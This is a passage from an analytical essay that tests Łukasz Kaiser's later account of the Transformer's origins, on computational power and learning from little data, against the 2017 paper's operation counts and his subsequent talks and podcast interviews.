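In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, an RNN without attention scored below 70 on the small collection, and adding attention raised the score to 88.3. Attention therefore added at least 18 points, while the later switch from an RNN with attention to a Transformer added 3. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues described the version with attention as highly data-efficient, so Kaiser had good reason to connect attention with learning from little data two and a half years before the Transformer. But the same result weakens his use of parsing as an argument for the Transformer in particular,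 since most of the improvement came from adding attention to an RNN.

Kaiser also pointed out that ChatGPT can parse sentences although the internet contains few worked examples of parsing. That's weaker evidence, because the model was trained on a huge number of ordinary sentences, and nobody has trained an equally large RNN on the same text for comparison.

### More computation or less

Kaiser's view of computation is the part of the talk that is hardest to reconcile with the 2017 paper, "Attention Is All You Need". He saw computation that grows with n² as a sign of power, whereas Vaswani and colleagues compared layers by how much computation they needed and presented self-attention as the option that needed less for sentences.

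By the formulas in "Attention Is All You Need", a self-attention layer processing a sentence of n = 50 tokens, with vectors of d = 512 numbers, needs n²d = 50² × 512, or 1.28 million operations. A recurrent layer needs nd² = 50 × 512², or 13.1 million. With vectors of this size, self-attention needs more operations than recurrence only when the sentence is longer than 512 tokens.

These formulas cover only the step that combines information from different words. Each layer of the Transformer also has to compute the queries, keys and values, recombine the heads' outputs, and pass every word through a small feed-forward network. With the dimensions given in the paper, these other steps take about 157 million multiplications for 50 tokens, while comparing words and mixing their values takes about 2.6 million. The part that grows with n² is thus less than 2 per cent of the work, and nearly all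 the rest grows in proportion to n, as in an RNN.

Kaiser is right about what happens as the sequence length n grows without limit while the representation dimension d stays fixed. Theorists define computational power that way, and the definition suits reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before answering. It has little to do with the sentences the team was translating in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" emphasized that the Transformer needed less computation to train. The base model took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train for German, roughly a seventh of the figure for Google's RNN system.

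Kaiser has also treated the growth as a problem. He said in the talk that researchers work a lot on making the n² part faster. In *Reformer* (2020), he and two colleagues proposed a variant of the Transformer that uses less memory and computation on long texts.

### A motive or a later view

Kaiser introduced his scheme as "The way I think about it now, a decade later", in contrast to the old hope that the RNN would be the last model. The wording suggests that he arrived at the scheme over time. A few minutes later, though, he said that "the first motivation on my journey" was the wish for a model that was more powerful and at least as learnable. In announcing the talk, OpenAI likewise traced the scheme's influence on his work back to the Transformer paper.

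The two statements are compatible if the interest was old and the explanation came later. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* shows that in 2015 Kaiser wanted more computational power together with parallel processing. The idea that the team designed the Transformer to learn from less data lacks supporting evidence from the time. Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing RNNs with self-attention, described nearly the opposite problem at GTC. He said Google had more training data than its best networks could process.

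The emphasis on data also fits Kaiser's later work closely enough to suggest hindsight. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, he wrote that such models "are more powerful than raw Transformers, learn from less data, generalize better". TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser*, an unofficial profile, quotes the post. A year later he used the same ideas about power and data to explain why the Transformer had improved on the RNN. After years of work on o1, he might naturally have seen the earlier advance in the same terms. Computational power is a plausible motive for Kaiser himself in 2017, but the talk alone can't establish that it was the team's.

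### The other interviews

Kaiser gave several more interviews over the following months, but the public summaries and programme notes contain little about the Transformer's origin. IQ Wiki's *Łukasz Kaiser* summarises two from November 2025. In an episode of The MAD Podcast published on 26 November, he reportedly described the Transformer as a general-purpose design. The discussion of its history starts at about 24 minutes. In an interview for the YouTube channel This Is World two days later, he reportedly explained how a technical approach to modelling sequences became widely used for language.

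This second summary is closer to the modest answer he gave at GTC than to a grand plan. But the wording is the wiki's, and the wiki isn't very reliable. It also lists Kaiser as co-founder and chief scientist of Pathway, a data company, from 2020, and that role does not appear in OpenAI's biography of him.

*The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google*, a podcast episode of 23 December 2025, looks like a more promising source. According to its notes, it spends more than four minutes on the story behind the paper, starting at 32:08, and then turns to whether the authors invented or discovered Transformers. The notes don't include Kaiser's answer.

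He had come close to answering that question in October, when an audience member at the OpenAI talk asked about learnability. Kaiser replied that computational power has a precise mathematical meaning but learnability has no good theory yet, and that existing theorems usually prove that nothing is easy to learn. He said researchers had made learnable models "by trying a lot of tricks" and knew they were good because they had tried them. He compared this to building aeroplanes without a theory of aerodynamics, by flapping things and throwing them into the air. His answer matches what Jones and Vaswani said about how the team came to drop the convolutions. It also limits how much the scheme can explain, because if nobody could predict which powerful models would be learnable, the team could aim for one but couldn't have chosen attention on the basis of that aim alone.

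By 2026 interest had moved to the Transformer's successors. The notes for the Unsupervised Learning episode list chapters on Transformers versus human learning and on what might come after Transformers, but none on the design's origin. They describe Kaiser as unsure whether Transformers can generalise as people do. The listings for the 5 May debate also announce an argument about the design's future, and don't record what he said about its past. He had earlier used the question about data to explain the Transformer's success, and it was now a reason to look for something better.
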